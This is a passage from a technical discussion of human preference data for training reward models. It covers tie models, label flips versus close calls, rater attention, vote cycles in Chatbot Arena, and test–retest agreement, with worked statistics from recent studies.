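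Liu and colleagues reject the Rao–Kupper model because it adds a parameter that someone has to tune, and a version with five grades would need three. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, largely answer this objection by learning the parameters from the data. They place thresholds ζ along the margin scale, and the chance that a rater's answer is no higher than grade k is

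σ(ζ_k − Δ).

With only two thresholds, at −α and α, this is the Rao–Kupper model. A seven-point scale needs six. If they lie at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, for example, raters of the sky pair would give 24% ties, 39% slight preferences, 27% ordinary preferences and 10% strong ones, counting both directions. For the boiling-point pair, 95% of answers would be "much better" in favour of 100 °C. The method needs a penalty on large thresholds, because otherwise a network that already orders all the training pairs correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up every reward and threshold together.

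Older methods adjust the Bradley–Terry loss. One, from Meta's Llama 2, requires a larger margin for a stronger preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) introduced another, which multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strong the preference is graded, so a slight preference counts a third as much as a strong one. This method scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% for both the ordinary loss and the Llama 2 version.

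Afsharrad and colleagues compared their approach with such methods on two datasets, three language models and two benchmarks. Their best version, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, came first in seven of the twelve comparisons. They also report that its mistakes on RewardBench were much less confident, with an average wrong margin of 0.5, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Some of that difference may only reflect scale, since the penalty on thresholds keeps all rewards small.

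They then corrupted the training labels in two ways. "Shifted" labels moved up or down by one grade, and "random" labels came from anywhere on the seven-point scale.

| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench average, shifted labels | RewardBench average, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

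Shifting a label by one grade can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it never reverses a preference. It resembles the error of a rater who is unsure how strong her preference is. A random label resembles a lapse and reverses a clear preference three times in seven, so with 25% random labels, about 11% of the clear preferences point the wrong way. The one-grade shifts did little damage and the random labels did a lot, as one would expect if the direction of a label matters more than its exact grade.

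The paper's text claims that performance with 25% random labels matches the clean baseline. It does on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, but on RewardBench it is four points lower. That gap may not mean much, since accuracy rose by the same amount when the share of shifted labels went from 75% to 100%. The researchers ran these tests only on their own model, so the results don't show that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would be any less robust to such labels.

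### Should raters have to choose?

HelpSteer2-Preference deliberately gave raters no tie option. They compared pairs of responses from HelpSteer2 on a scale with three grades in each direction, and could also answer that neither response was valid. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues wanted to discourage raters from avoiding a choice and make them look harder at small differences.

How much a forced choice is worth depends on what an undecided rater does. Suppose she has a faint impression below her threshold, as in the Rao–Kupper model, and goes with it when she has to choose. Her label then contains information that a tie would have hidden. If she has no impression at all, or doesn't bother to consult it, her label is a coin toss. With ν = 3, the number of labels needed to tell a margin of 0.2 from an exact tie is roughly:

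| Form | What undecided raters do | Labels needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | Follow a faint impression | 400 |
| A or B | Toss a coin | 710 |
| A, tie or B | Declare a tie | 360 |

A tie button would cut the work by half if undecided raters choose at random, but by only a tenth if they follow their impressions. So the statistical case for ties is strong only if forced choices are close to random.

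Wang, Bukharin and colleagues offer some evidence that close pairs aren't ties, but indifferent raters could easily have produced the same result. The raters had also scored each response on its own, and when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. However, each pair had three to five raters, and the researchers averaged only the three most similar answers. If indifferent raters choose between the two "slightly better" options at random, all three of three raters will agree 25% of the time, at least three of four will agree 62.5% of the time, and at least three of five will always agree.

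Leaving out the button also didn't get rid of ties. On 22% of pairs, the averaged preference rounded to zero, for example when two raters slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. The researchers discarded these pairs before training. Afsharrad and colleagues appear to have kept them, since their 9,125 pairs match the total before this step. If so, the "ties" in their HelpSteer2 experiments are pairs that raters disagreed on but never called equal.

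A forced choice may also reflect influences unrelated to quality. HelpSteer2-Preference raters preferred the second response on 41.6% of pairs and the first on 36.5%, and most of this gap came from slight preferences. The second response may have been better more often, since it also received the higher helpfulness score more often. But the researchers also consider it possible that the response raters read last made a stronger impression, and such an effect would matter most when the two responses are close in quality.

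### What a draw means

The argument for recording ties assumes that a tie marks a close pair. Tang and colleagues question a similar assumption in Chatbot Arena. Rating systems for language models treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally capable, and move their ratings closer together. The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. Skipping the updates for draws improved the predictions by a relative 0.5–3% on average in all four rating systems, even though the test still included draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference.

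Draws also had little to do with how close the two models' ratings were, and were slightly less common only in the tenth of votes with the widest rating gaps. They depended more on the question. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, presumably because both models gave the right answer. Users were more likely to pick a winner on the most subjective questions.

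This counts against draws as evidence about *models*, but it fits the view that draws mark close pairs of *responses*. If a strong and a weak model both answer that water boils at 100 °C, their responses are equally good, and a draw is the correct label. A reward model learns from responses, so the usual objection to counting draws in a ranking doesn't apply to training one.

The Rao–Kupper model also makes the weak link with ratings less surprising. If 36% of votes between equally rated models are draws, a gap of 100 Elo points would lower that share only to 34% under the Rao–Kupper model, a drop similar to the one Tang and colleagues found for the widest gaps. A gap of 200 points would lower it to 27%.

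A harder problem is that raters may choose "tie" for different reasons. Both responses may be good, both may be useless, or the rater may not want to read them. A margin of zero is right in the first two cases, though a developer would still want to know when both are useless, and HelpSteer2-Preference has a separate "neither response is valid" option for this. The third case is a lapse, which a tie button doesn't prevent. If 5% of raters call the boiling-point pair a tie without reading it and the developer splits those ties, the margin falls from 6 to about 3.6, just as it would if they had clicked A or B at random. Dropping ties instead of splitting them removes these lapses but risks inflating the margins on close pairs.

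Raters may also differ in how readily they declare a tie. In the Rao–Kupper model, someone with a threshold of 0.25 calls two equal responses a tie 12% of the time, and someone with a threshold of 2 does so 76% of the time, even if both perceive quality in the same way. Raj found that PRISM's raters use a 0–100 scale in very different ways, so they would probably use a tie button differently too. A developer who knows which rater gave each label can fit a threshold for each person. Without that information, the developer can't tell whether a tie came from someone who rarely declares one or someone who often does.

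Constructing ties instead of asking raters for them avoids these difficulties. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts written to have several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Rewards of 3.0 for "red", 2.6 for "green" and 0.5 for "brown" would pass, so the test allows small preferences among correct answers.

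Leading models of mid-2025 scored between 67% and 91% on these prompts. The model with the highest overall average, 84.1%, scored only 81.2% on them. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) left these prompts out of its evaluation, in which judges choose the best of four responses and cannot record a tie.

Scores on the ties prompts predict how well a reward model chooses the best of 16 responses less accurately than scores on most of the benchmark do. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the tasks they used for this comparison tests the skill the ties prompts measure. If "red" and "green" are both correct, a reward model that strongly prefers "red" does just as well when it only has to pick one correct answer. But in reinforcement learning, the same preference would teach the language model to answer "red" every time.

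## Can recorded choices alone separate errors from close calls?

Most preference datasets have one label per pair and no second session with the same raters, so a developer who wants to know how many labels are wrong can use only the recorded choices. Those choices can show roughly how often raters flip labels if the dataset includes clear pairs and the developer has good estimates of the margins. They rarely show which labels the raters flipped, and they can't reveal a difference that most raters overlook.

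### What a single minority label is worth

The first section gave the probability that a label for the worse response comes from a flip. The formula is simpler as odds. A flip produces such a label with probability εσ(Δ) and an honest choice with probability (1 − ε)σ(−Δ), so the odds of a flip are e^Δ · ε/(1 − ε). Taking logarithms gives

log-odds of a flip = logit(ε) + Δ,

where logit(ε) = log(ε/(1 − ε)). At a flip rate of 5%, logit(ε) is −2.94, and each extra unit of margin multiplies the odds by 2.7.

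| Margin Δ | Chance that a minority label is a flip (5% flips) | Chance that it is a lapse (10% random answers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 17% |
| 2 | 28% | 32% |
| 4 | 74% | 76% |
| 6 | 95% | 96% |

On an exact tie, a dissenting label gives no evidence about whether the rater made a mistake, so the chance that it was flipped stays at 5%, the rate for all labels. That chance reaches 50% at a margin of 2.94. If raters flip only 1% of their labels, it reaches 50% at a margin of 4.6.

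The last column describes raters who answer at random 10% of the time, which has the same effect on the choices as flipping 5% of answers. A developer therefore cannot determine which column applies, however many labels they collect. The difference hardly matters on clear pairs, but on close pairs the probability of a lapse is twice as high in the last column, because a random answer counts as a lapse even when it matches the rater's own judgement.

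Some methods look for suspicious labels without assuming a flip rate. *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani, 2013) adds a separate shift to the log-odds of every training example, which can absorb a label that fits badly. A penalty of λ times the size of each shift keeps most shifts at zero. In preference pairs, a minority label gets a nonzero shift only if σ(Δ) exceeds λ, so the penalty acts as a cut-off on the margin. At λ = 0.95 the cut-off is 2.94, which is also where the log-odds rule reaches 50% for a 5% flip rate.

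Tibshirani used λ = 0.1 to train a model that recognises people's names in text. At that setting, every label that the model assigns a probability below 90% gets a shift. That may suit names, which are rarely ambiguous, but on the sky pair it would treat the labels on both sides as errors.

Tibshirani also warns that an example the model fits badly is not necessarily mislabelled, since the model may be wrong. Wrong labels can distort the model so that they no longer look unusual, or so that correct labels look suspicious. The log-odds rule has the same weakness, because in practice the margin comes from a reward model trained on the labels being checked.

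### Why the flip rate shows only on clear pairs

The rule also needs ε, which can't be estimated from close pairs. Raters may differ in how sharply they respond to a difference in quality. A rater with slope s judges the better response to be better with probability σ(sΔ), and a steeper slope means less noise in her impressions. For example, one rater might have slope 1 and never flip a label, while another has slope 1.25 and flips 10% of her labels.

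| Margin Δ | Slope 1, no flips | Slope 1.25, 10% flips | Labels needed to tell them apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 770,000 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 14,000 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 83.9% | 410 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 89.5% | 40 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90.0% | 16 |

Each percentage is the chance that a label is for the better response. The last column assumes a test that wrongly reports flips at most 5% of the time and detects them at least 80% of the time.

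Near a margin of zero, σ(sΔ) is about ½ + sΔ/4. With flips, the share of labels for the better response becomes ½ + (1 − 2ε)sΔ/4. Close pairs can therefore be used to estimate only the product (1 − 2ε)s, which is 1 for both raters. On clear pairs, the slope hardly matters because both raters nearly always judge correctly, so dissent points to flips. At a margin of 6, one minority label among 16 is enough to suspect flips, because careful raters would produce at least one only 4% of the time, while raters with 10% flips would do so 82% of the time. Lower flip rates take more labels to detect, about 57 for 5% flips at the same margin.

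Even these numbers are optimistic, because the test compares two raters specified in advance. If a dataset contained only pairs with a margin of 1, a slope of 1.32 with 10% flips and a slope of 2.04 with 20% flips would both produce 73.1%, and no number of labels would be enough to distinguish them. A developer needs pairs at several margins, some close enough to measure the slope and some clear enough to measure the flip rate.

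The agreement rate can't separate errors from close calls either. Anthropic's 63% fits margins that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.36 and no flipped labels, but it also fits a standard deviation of about 2.1 with 10% of labels flipped.

Under the narrower bell curve, only about three pairs in a thousand are clear, with a margin above 4, but that is still some 500 pairs in a dataset of 150,000. On those pairs, careful raters would cast about six minority labels, and raters who flip 5% of their labels would cast about 30. If the developer knew the margins, one label per pair would be plenty to tell the two kinds of rater apart.

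But nobody knows the true margins, and a small error in estimating them looks the same as flipped labels. Suppose the reward model estimates a margin of 4 for a group of pairs when the true margin is 2.5. Careful raters then choose the worse response 7.6% of the time instead of the 1.8% expected from the estimate, and the developer reports a flip rate of 6% even though the raters flipped no labels.

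Without any information about margins, recorded choices fit almost any mix of errors and close calls. In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry formula alone put 33.6% of 300,000 labels on the response with the lower reward. Someone who saw only the labels, one per pair, could explain them equally well by assuming that every pair had an obvious winner and that raters flipped about a third of their answers.

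### Lapses and trembles in older research

Psychologists who study perception have dealt with this problem for decades. They ask people to compare two lights or sounds and plot the share of correct answers against the physical difference. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The Psychometric Function II*, describe this curve with a threshold, a slope and a "lapse rate", which is the rate of errors that don't depend on the stimulus. For a choice between two options, the curve starts at 50% correct and levels off at 100% minus the lapse rate. If it has a logistic shape between these limits, it is equivalent to the flip formula, and their lapse rate equals ε.

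Researchers used to fix the lapse rate at zero or a small constant and fit the other parameters. *Fitting the psychometric function* warns that fixing a parameter at the wrong value biases the estimate of the parameter of interest by an unknown amount. *The psychometric function*, the companion to Wichmann and Hill's paper, studies this problem with simulations.

Ignoring flips can bias the fitted slope substantially. Suppose raters have a slope of 1 and flip 5% of their labels, and a developer who assumes no flips fits a slope to equal numbers of labels at margins of 1, 2, 4 and 6. The fitted slope is 0.64. Flips on the clear pairs are so improbable under a slope of 1 that even a few of them flatten the whole fitted curve. At a margin of 1, the model then predicts that raters will choose the better response 66% of the time, whereas a careful judgement favours it 73% of the time. Clear pairs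 cause the most bias in a model without a flip rate, but they are also the only pairs that can be used to estimate that rate.

Economists arrived at the same two kinds of error while studying choices between gambles. In the 1990s, David Harless and Colin Camerer modeled only flips, giving every choice the same chance of a slip, however much better one gamble was. John Hey and Chris Orme instead modeled only close calls, adding noise to the difference in value so that mistakes are rare when the difference is large. Graham Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Robert Sugden later combined a constant "tremble" with preferences that vary from one choice to the next.

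In preference learning, the tremble appears as the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues added to the Bradley–Terry formula. Under the plain formula, a label for 50 °C at a margin of 6 gives a loss of 6.0, and the loss keeps growing with the margin. The added term caps the loss from any one label at 3.0, which protects the reward model from a few misclicks, but the 10% was an assumption.

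In *B-Pref*, a simulated rater with a slope of zero and no flips picks either option with equal probability. So does a rater that always identifies the better option but has each choice flipped with 50% probability. The recorded choices therefore can't distinguish the two settings.

Unlike AI developers, psychologists can set the physical difference between two options themselves. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had fixed the gap in advance, in steps from −3 to 3. The fitted slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six, among people doing the same simple task.

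Such differences can look like flips when a developer pools the labels. If equal numbers of labels come from the people with the flattest and steepest of these curves, and neither person ever flips, together they choose correctly 77% of the time at a gap of 1 and 90% at a gap of 3. A single rater with a slope of 1.66 and 10% flips would match both figures and be only two percentage points off at a gap of 2. The person with the flat curve still struggles at a gap of 3, which looks like carelessness in the pooled data.

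Knowing who gave each label solves part of the problem, because the developer can fit a separate curve for each person. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots. The method trains one reward model for everyone and gives each rater a separate slope, which may be negative for someone who consistently picks the worse option. The raters don't need to label the same pairs. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, the method got the direction of the rewards right about 99% of the time.

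The condition about the majority is necessary because every choice probability stays the same if all rewards and all slopes change sign together. In the flip formula, flipping 95% of labels under reversed rewards likewise gives the same choice probabilities as flipping 5% under the true rewards. Choices can therefore identify a flip rate only if the developer assumes that it is below one half.

A single slope per rater also describes misclicks poorly. If a rater has a slope of 1 and 10% of their choices are flipped, the best-matching slope without flips is 0.78 at a margin of 1 and 0.51 at a margin of 4. The method of Hosseini and colleagues would have to use a slope between the two, and would treat a good judge who sometimes misclicks as a mediocre judge.

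### A flip rate estimated from held-out labels

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate of a flip rate from recorded choices, although its raters compared crystals rather than text. Experts in materials science and condensed-matter physics looked at diagrams of the electron energies in two crystals and picked the one with the flatter band near a reference energy. Excluding ties, they gave 3,504 labels on 2,953 pairs, and most pairs had only one label.

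The researchers trained a reward network on four fifths of the pairs and froze it. They then computed the margins on the remaining fifth and estimated the slope and the flip rate together. They repeated this process until every pair had served as a test pair. The estimated flip rate was 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 9.2%.

Testing on held-out pairs is essential because the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. If it has memorised a flipped label, its margin agrees with that label and the flip goes undetected. On part of the data, with margins computed more crudely, the estimated flip rate was 6.8% on training labels and 30.4% on held-out ones.

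To check the estimator, the researchers took 2,714 pairs labelled by a numerical score and reversed a known share of the labels. They repeated the check with the cruder margin, which relies on an approximation developed for diffusion models, the type of generator they used for crystals.

| Labels reversed | Estimated flip rate | Estimate with the cruder margin | Reversed labels among the most suspicious |
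| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% | – |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% | 33% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% | 34% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% | 38% |

The estimates in the second column are fairly accurate, though a true flip rate of 20% was estimated as 28%. The third column shows how much the estimates depend on the margins. With the cruder margins, the estimator reported a 21% flip rate when no labels had been flipped, and it gave 193 correct labels a more than 95% probability of being flipped. On the experts' labels, it would have reported a flip rate of 20% instead of 5%.

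The last column is calculated from the paper's figures for how much more common reversed labels were among the most suspicious pairs than in a random selection. The researchers ranked the labels by a formula equivalent to the log-odds rule and took as many from the top as the estimated flip rate implied. Only about a third of those were reversed. A developer who flipped them all would have introduced about two errors for every one removed, even with a fairly accurate estimate of how many labels were reversed.

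The benchmark is also easier than real preference data in one respect. Before the reversals, its labels always followed the score, so close pairs had no minority labels. The test shows that the estimator can distinguish reversed labels from the network's own mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the estimator can distinguish them from human indecision.

Okabe and colleagues mention close calls as one cause of mistaken labels, but their formula includes close calls in the ordinary Bradley–Terry randomness, so the 5% doesn't include them. The interval also doesn't prove that any flips occurred, because the method only allows rates above zero and returned 1.6% when there were none. The method also assumes the frozen network's margins are correct and fits one slope to all the experts. If their slopes varied as much as those in the bar experiment, some of the 5% would be an artefact of fitting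 one slope.

A separate set of labels allows a rough check that needs no reward network. Ten experts judged the same 200 pairs and cast about eight votes per pair, not counting ties. On 52.5% of the pairs, no two experts picked opposite sides. If each expert flips a share ε of their votes independently, the probability that none of eight votes is flipped is (1 − ε)^8, which drops below 52.5% once ε exceeds about 8%. Even if every pair had an obvious winner, the flip rate could hardly be much higher than 8%, though sampling error might raise this limit to about 9%. The limit is consistent with the 5% estimate, but few preference datasets have eight votes per pair.

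The estimate uses a statistical method from *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara, 2026). The general version of the method does not model how errors arise. It looks for data that have low probability under the fitted model, and it recovers the true share of errors only if the errors are among those data. Flips on close pairs are not, because the model gives either choice a substantial probability. Applying one version of their formula to flips, with the same setting that Okabe and colleagues used, recovers 83% of the true rate at a margin of 6 but less than 1% at a margin of 0.2. Okabe and colleagues avoid this underestimate by including the flip formula in the model.

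### Large differences that raters don't notice

So far, a margin has meant a difference in quality that raters perceive with some noise. Xing's main argument concerns differences that they barely perceive at all. In the model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

d + aΔ,

where Δ is now the margin that a rater would see after careful thought. The multiplier a stands for attention, and d is a default, such as a habit of picking the response on the left or the one in a familiar format. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case with full attention (a = 1) and no default (d = 0) on every pair.

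Suppose the missing year in one of the compound-interest solutions is worth a margin of 4 to anyone who notices it. If attention to that detail is 0.05, the log-odds are 0.2 and 55% of raters choose the correct solution. The two accounts of the blue sky, with a margin of 0.2 and full attention, produce the same 55%. A reward model learns a margin of 0.2 for both pairs, which is right for the sky pair but far below the margin of 4 for the compound-interest pair.

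More labels would only confirm the 55%. Xing proves that, for a single pair, labels carry information only about the product aΔ, not about its two factors separately. Without defaults, a developer can still trust the majority, because attention can shrink a difference but not reverse it. But a default can make the majority wrong. If the friendlier tone of the wrong solution adds a default of −0.6, only 40% of raters choose the correct one. Xing shows that if every pair may have its own default, *any* set of rewards is compatible with any set of choice probabilities. A larger network or a different training loss can't help, since the information isn't in the labels.

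Even when low attention doesn't mislead, it also increases the number of labels needed. With full attention, one label on the compound-interest pair identifies the better solution 98% of the time. At an attention of 0.05, Xing's bound implies that no method can keep the risk of error to 5% with fewer than 82 labels, and a majority vote needs about 270. When differences are this faint, halving the attention quadruples the number of labels needed. Paying each rater to read more carefully may therefore be cheaper than hiring more raters.

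The flip rate doesn't capture differences that raters miss, either. Misclicks happen occasionally on all kinds of pairs, so they cause unexpected disagreement on clear pairs. But when raters regularly overlook the same kind of detail, the reward model learns to treat such pairs as close. If the crystal experts all tended to miss the same kind of detail, the 5% estimate would not include those errors.

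In the bar experiment, a single label carried almost no information about the size of the difference. Xing calculates that a label carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target and 0.0001 bits about how large the gap was. Response times carried more information about the gap, and a later section discusses them along with other extra measurements.

### Testing for cycles in arena votes

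Uneven attention can show up in the recorded choices when several responses to one prompt are compared in overlapping pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C must equal the log-odds of A over C.

Xing gives an example in which this fails. The careful rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but raters notice the difference between B and C far more easily than the others. With log-odds of 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. Every majority agrees with the careful rewards. Yet the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 2.0 instead of zero, so no set of rewards can reproduce all three preferences exactly. If the dataset contains the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The reward model ranks B first,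 even though most raters prefer A to B, because B's large margin over C raises its fitted reward.

Xing looked for such cycles in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 language models. Xing dropped ties, then dropped pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, and kept the largest connected group, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Any set of scores would leave at least 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, squared and weighted by votes, unexplained. Sampling noise alone also produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them (p = 0.008).

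The votes therefore don't fit any single score per model, but the misfit is tiny. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after correcting for noise. A vote carries at most one bit. The result holds if the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each side, and is no longer significant when the analysis also includes pairs with few votes.

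Xing does not claim that inattention caused the cycles. The votes combine many users and prompts, so a model that does well on programming questions and badly on poems can create a cycle even when every user is attentive. Groups of users with lasting, opposed tastes can also create one. The platform also chose which models to pair, and the test takes those choices as given.

Flipped labels would also produce cycles, though probably weaker ones, because they bend the curve. In the earlier example with 20% of labels flipped, the log-odds around the circle add up to only 0.1 away from zero. The test can't separate these explanations or identify the pairs on which users missed something. No single triangle of models stood out more than one would expect among so many, so the evidence comes only from the total.

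## Where rater disagreement concentrates

A single dissenting label rarely shows whether the rater made a mistake, but mistakes, close calls and differences in taste leave different patterns across a dataset. These patterns appear in how disagreement changes as the choice between two options gets clearer, and in whether raters give the same answer when asked again.

### What each view predicts

If disagreement comes from chance on close pairs, it should fall as the margin grows and almost vanish on obvious pairs. A tie button doesn't change this prediction, since ties should also become rarer as the margin grows. Flipped labels keep disagreement from falling below a minimum level, but this is noticeable only on clear pairs. At a margin of 1, 5% flips raise disagreement only from 39% to 41%, while at a margin of 4 they raise it from 3.5% to 12%.

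Lasting differences in taste become visible when raters answer twice, because people who want different things disagree with one another but repeat themselves.

| Pair | Two people disagree | One person changes her answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sky pair, margin 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| Boiling-point pair, margin 6, no flips | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Boiling-point pair, margin 6, 5% flips | 10% | 10% |
| Necklace pair, half the raters at +3 and half at −3 | 50% | 9% |

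The gap between the two columns measures taste directly. Let p be one person's own probability of choosing A, which may differ from one person to the next. She changes her answer between two sessions with probability 2p(1 − p). Call the average of this over all raters w. Two different people disagree with probability b = 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average of p. Subtracting gives

b − w = 2 · Var(p).

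If b and w are equal, everyone has the same probability of choosing A, and differences in taste explain none of the disagreement, however much there is. For the necklace pair, b − w is 0.41, so the variance is about 0.205, close to the maximum of 0.25. Using the formula requires several raters per pair and two answers from each rater.

Missing a fact can look like a difference in taste in this test, because a rater who overlooks the missing year in the compound-interest solution may overlook it again.

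### Strong preferences change too

The latest test–retest data, from October 2026, are in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their first answers. The researchers counted a match whenever a participant preferred the same response again, however strongly.

| First answer | Comparisons | Same side again | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
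| Slightly better | 29 | 17 (58.6%) | 41–74% |
| Much better | 46 | 34 (73.9%) | 60–84% |

Raters repeated their stronger preferences more often, as one would expect if those preferences came from wider margins, but the difference of 15.3 percentage points (standard error 11.2) may be chance. Two groups with the same true repeat rate would differ by at least this much about one time in six. The 95% interval runs from −7 to 37 points, and it should be wider because the answers came from only ten people and each person's answers are probably correlated. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take about 150 repeats in each group.

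The 12 strong preferences that raters failed to repeat are more surprising. If every "much better" pair were obvious, raters would have to flip 15% of their answers to produce a repeat rate of 74%. That is a high error rate for people judging responses to their own questions. Misclicks are also an unlikely cause, because the form listed five answers in order, so a click one button away from "A much better" only gives "A slightly better".

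Chance on close pairs explains the numbers more easily. Suppose that no rater flips or lapses, that margins follow the bell curve used in earlier sections, and that each session brings fresh random impressions. Suppose also that a rater reports a tie if her impressions differ by less than 0.5 and says "much better" if they differ by more than 2. These cut-offs give 18% ties, 46% slight preferences and 36% strong ones, nearly the same as in the study's main data. Together, these assumptions predict the following repeat rates.

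| First answer | Recorded | Predicted if the second answer may be a tie | Predicted if the second answer always picks a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly better | 59% | 50% | 60% |
| Much better | 74% | 64% | 72% |

If the second session used the same form, the middle column is the fairer comparison. There, the participants were somewhat more consistent than predicted, though by less than two standard errors, and they may have remembered some of their answers. The bell curve comes from other people's judgements of other responses, so its match with the last column could be chance. Still, raters who never make a mistake could easily change their minds this often.

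The predicted rates are low because a strong impression reflects both a real difference and luck, and the luck doesn't repeat. In this calculation, pairs rated "much better" have an average margin of only 1.2 in favour of the chosen response. About 15% of these ratings favour the response that the same rater would usually reject. Some of the 12 misses may be ties, which the published table doesn't separate from reversals. If the calculation is right about the proportions, roughly seven of the 12 were reversals.

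For each participant, the researchers had a language model screen 100 candidate pairs of responses and keep the 15 with the largest differences due to memory. Someone can evidently like two responses about equally even when their content differs a lot.

The researchers concluded that slight preferences were too unreliable and tested their reward model only on the 291 strong ones. They describe its accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the test–retest rate of 73.9%, but a model's accuracy can exceed that rate. Noise in either of a rater's two answers can make them disagree, whereas a prediction is compared with only one answer. Under the assumptions above, a model that predicted from the true margins would match about 85% of the strong labels.

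A rater's stated strength of preference is therefore a poor substitute for the margin. The choice and the stated strength come from the same impression, so selecting strong answers also selects those in which chance error made the difference seem larger. A developer who treated every "much better" pair as obvious would infer a flip rate of about 17% from the last column of the table, although the simulated raters never flip a label.

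A reward model's margins aren't independent of the labels either. Training on a label shifts the margin towards it, and even on new pairs the margins reflect mistakes that the raters tend to share. The same limit applies to the finding that GPT-4 agrees more with HH-RLHF labels as the models' margin grows.

### Agreement on clearer pairs

A more independent margin comes from something settled before anyone votes, such as how the two responses were produced. The oldest data of this kind are comparisons of Reddit post summaries, collected by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) relays how often the researchers who built that dataset agreed with each other. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when one came from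 a weaker model and the other from a person.

The rise in agreement from 65% to 80% is what we would expect if raters choose by chance on close pairs. The remaining 20% disagreement isn't necessarily the minimum, because people don't always write better summaries than a model does, so some of these "easy" pairs were probably close. Agreement rose to about 95% after discussion, but that is consistent with almost any cause of the original disagreement.

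The dataset also includes pairs with many votes. Two summaries of a post about planning a road trip across the US received 11 votes each. Another post came from someone in a relationship with a married man who was separated from his wife. All 22 votes went to a summary that explained this clearly, over one that left out the separation and garbled the part about friends. Even with 22 votes, an 11–11 split is compatible with a true preference anywhere between 31% and 69%, or with two equal-sized groups of raters who prefer opposite summaries. The unanimous vote makes a dissent rate above 13% unlikely. The two pairs don't show what is typical, because Gooding and Mansoor chose them to illustrate the extremes.

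Majority votes give a rough idea of how disagreement is spread across pairs. Across the whole dataset, raters agreed 72% of the time, and taking the majority of three raters raised this to 77%. If 77% is the rate at which a majority agrees with one further rater, we can compare it with the rates that different mixes of pairs would produce.

| Mix of pairs | Two single raters agree | A majority of three agrees with a further rater |
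| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs have the same margin | 72% | 78% |
| Margins follow a bell curve | 72% | 75% |
| Every pair is either certain or exactly tied | 72% | 72% |

On an exact tie, three people predict a fourth person's choice no better than one does. The improvement to 77% therefore suggests that much of the disagreement was on pairs with a real but moderate majority. It doesn't rule out errors, because if every pair had an obvious answer and raters flipped 17% of their labels, three raters would still predict a fourth's choice about 78% of the time.

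*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and has far more votes per pair, because 100 people from one university judged the same 400 pairs. Each pair contained an AI answer and a real answer from Zhihu, Quora or Reddit, and the raters chose the one they would rather like or endorse. The AI either wrote its answer directly, imitated a real example, or revised its draft to cut excessive explanation.

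The reported agreement is an average Cohen's κ, which compares two raters' agreement with what they would reach by chance if each chose at random but favored one kind of answer as often as they do overall. We can convert κ to a disagreement rate if we estimate the AI answers' share of votes from their share of majority wins (60% to 67%). The last two columns then show the two extremes of how the votes could have been distributed.

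| AI answer | κ | Two raters disagree | Dissenters per 100 if all pairs are alike | Tied pairs if the rest are unanimous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written directly | 0.672 | 16% | 9 | 31% |
| Imitating a real example | 0.760 | 11% | 6 | 22% |
| Revised | 0.727 | 12% | 6 | 24% |

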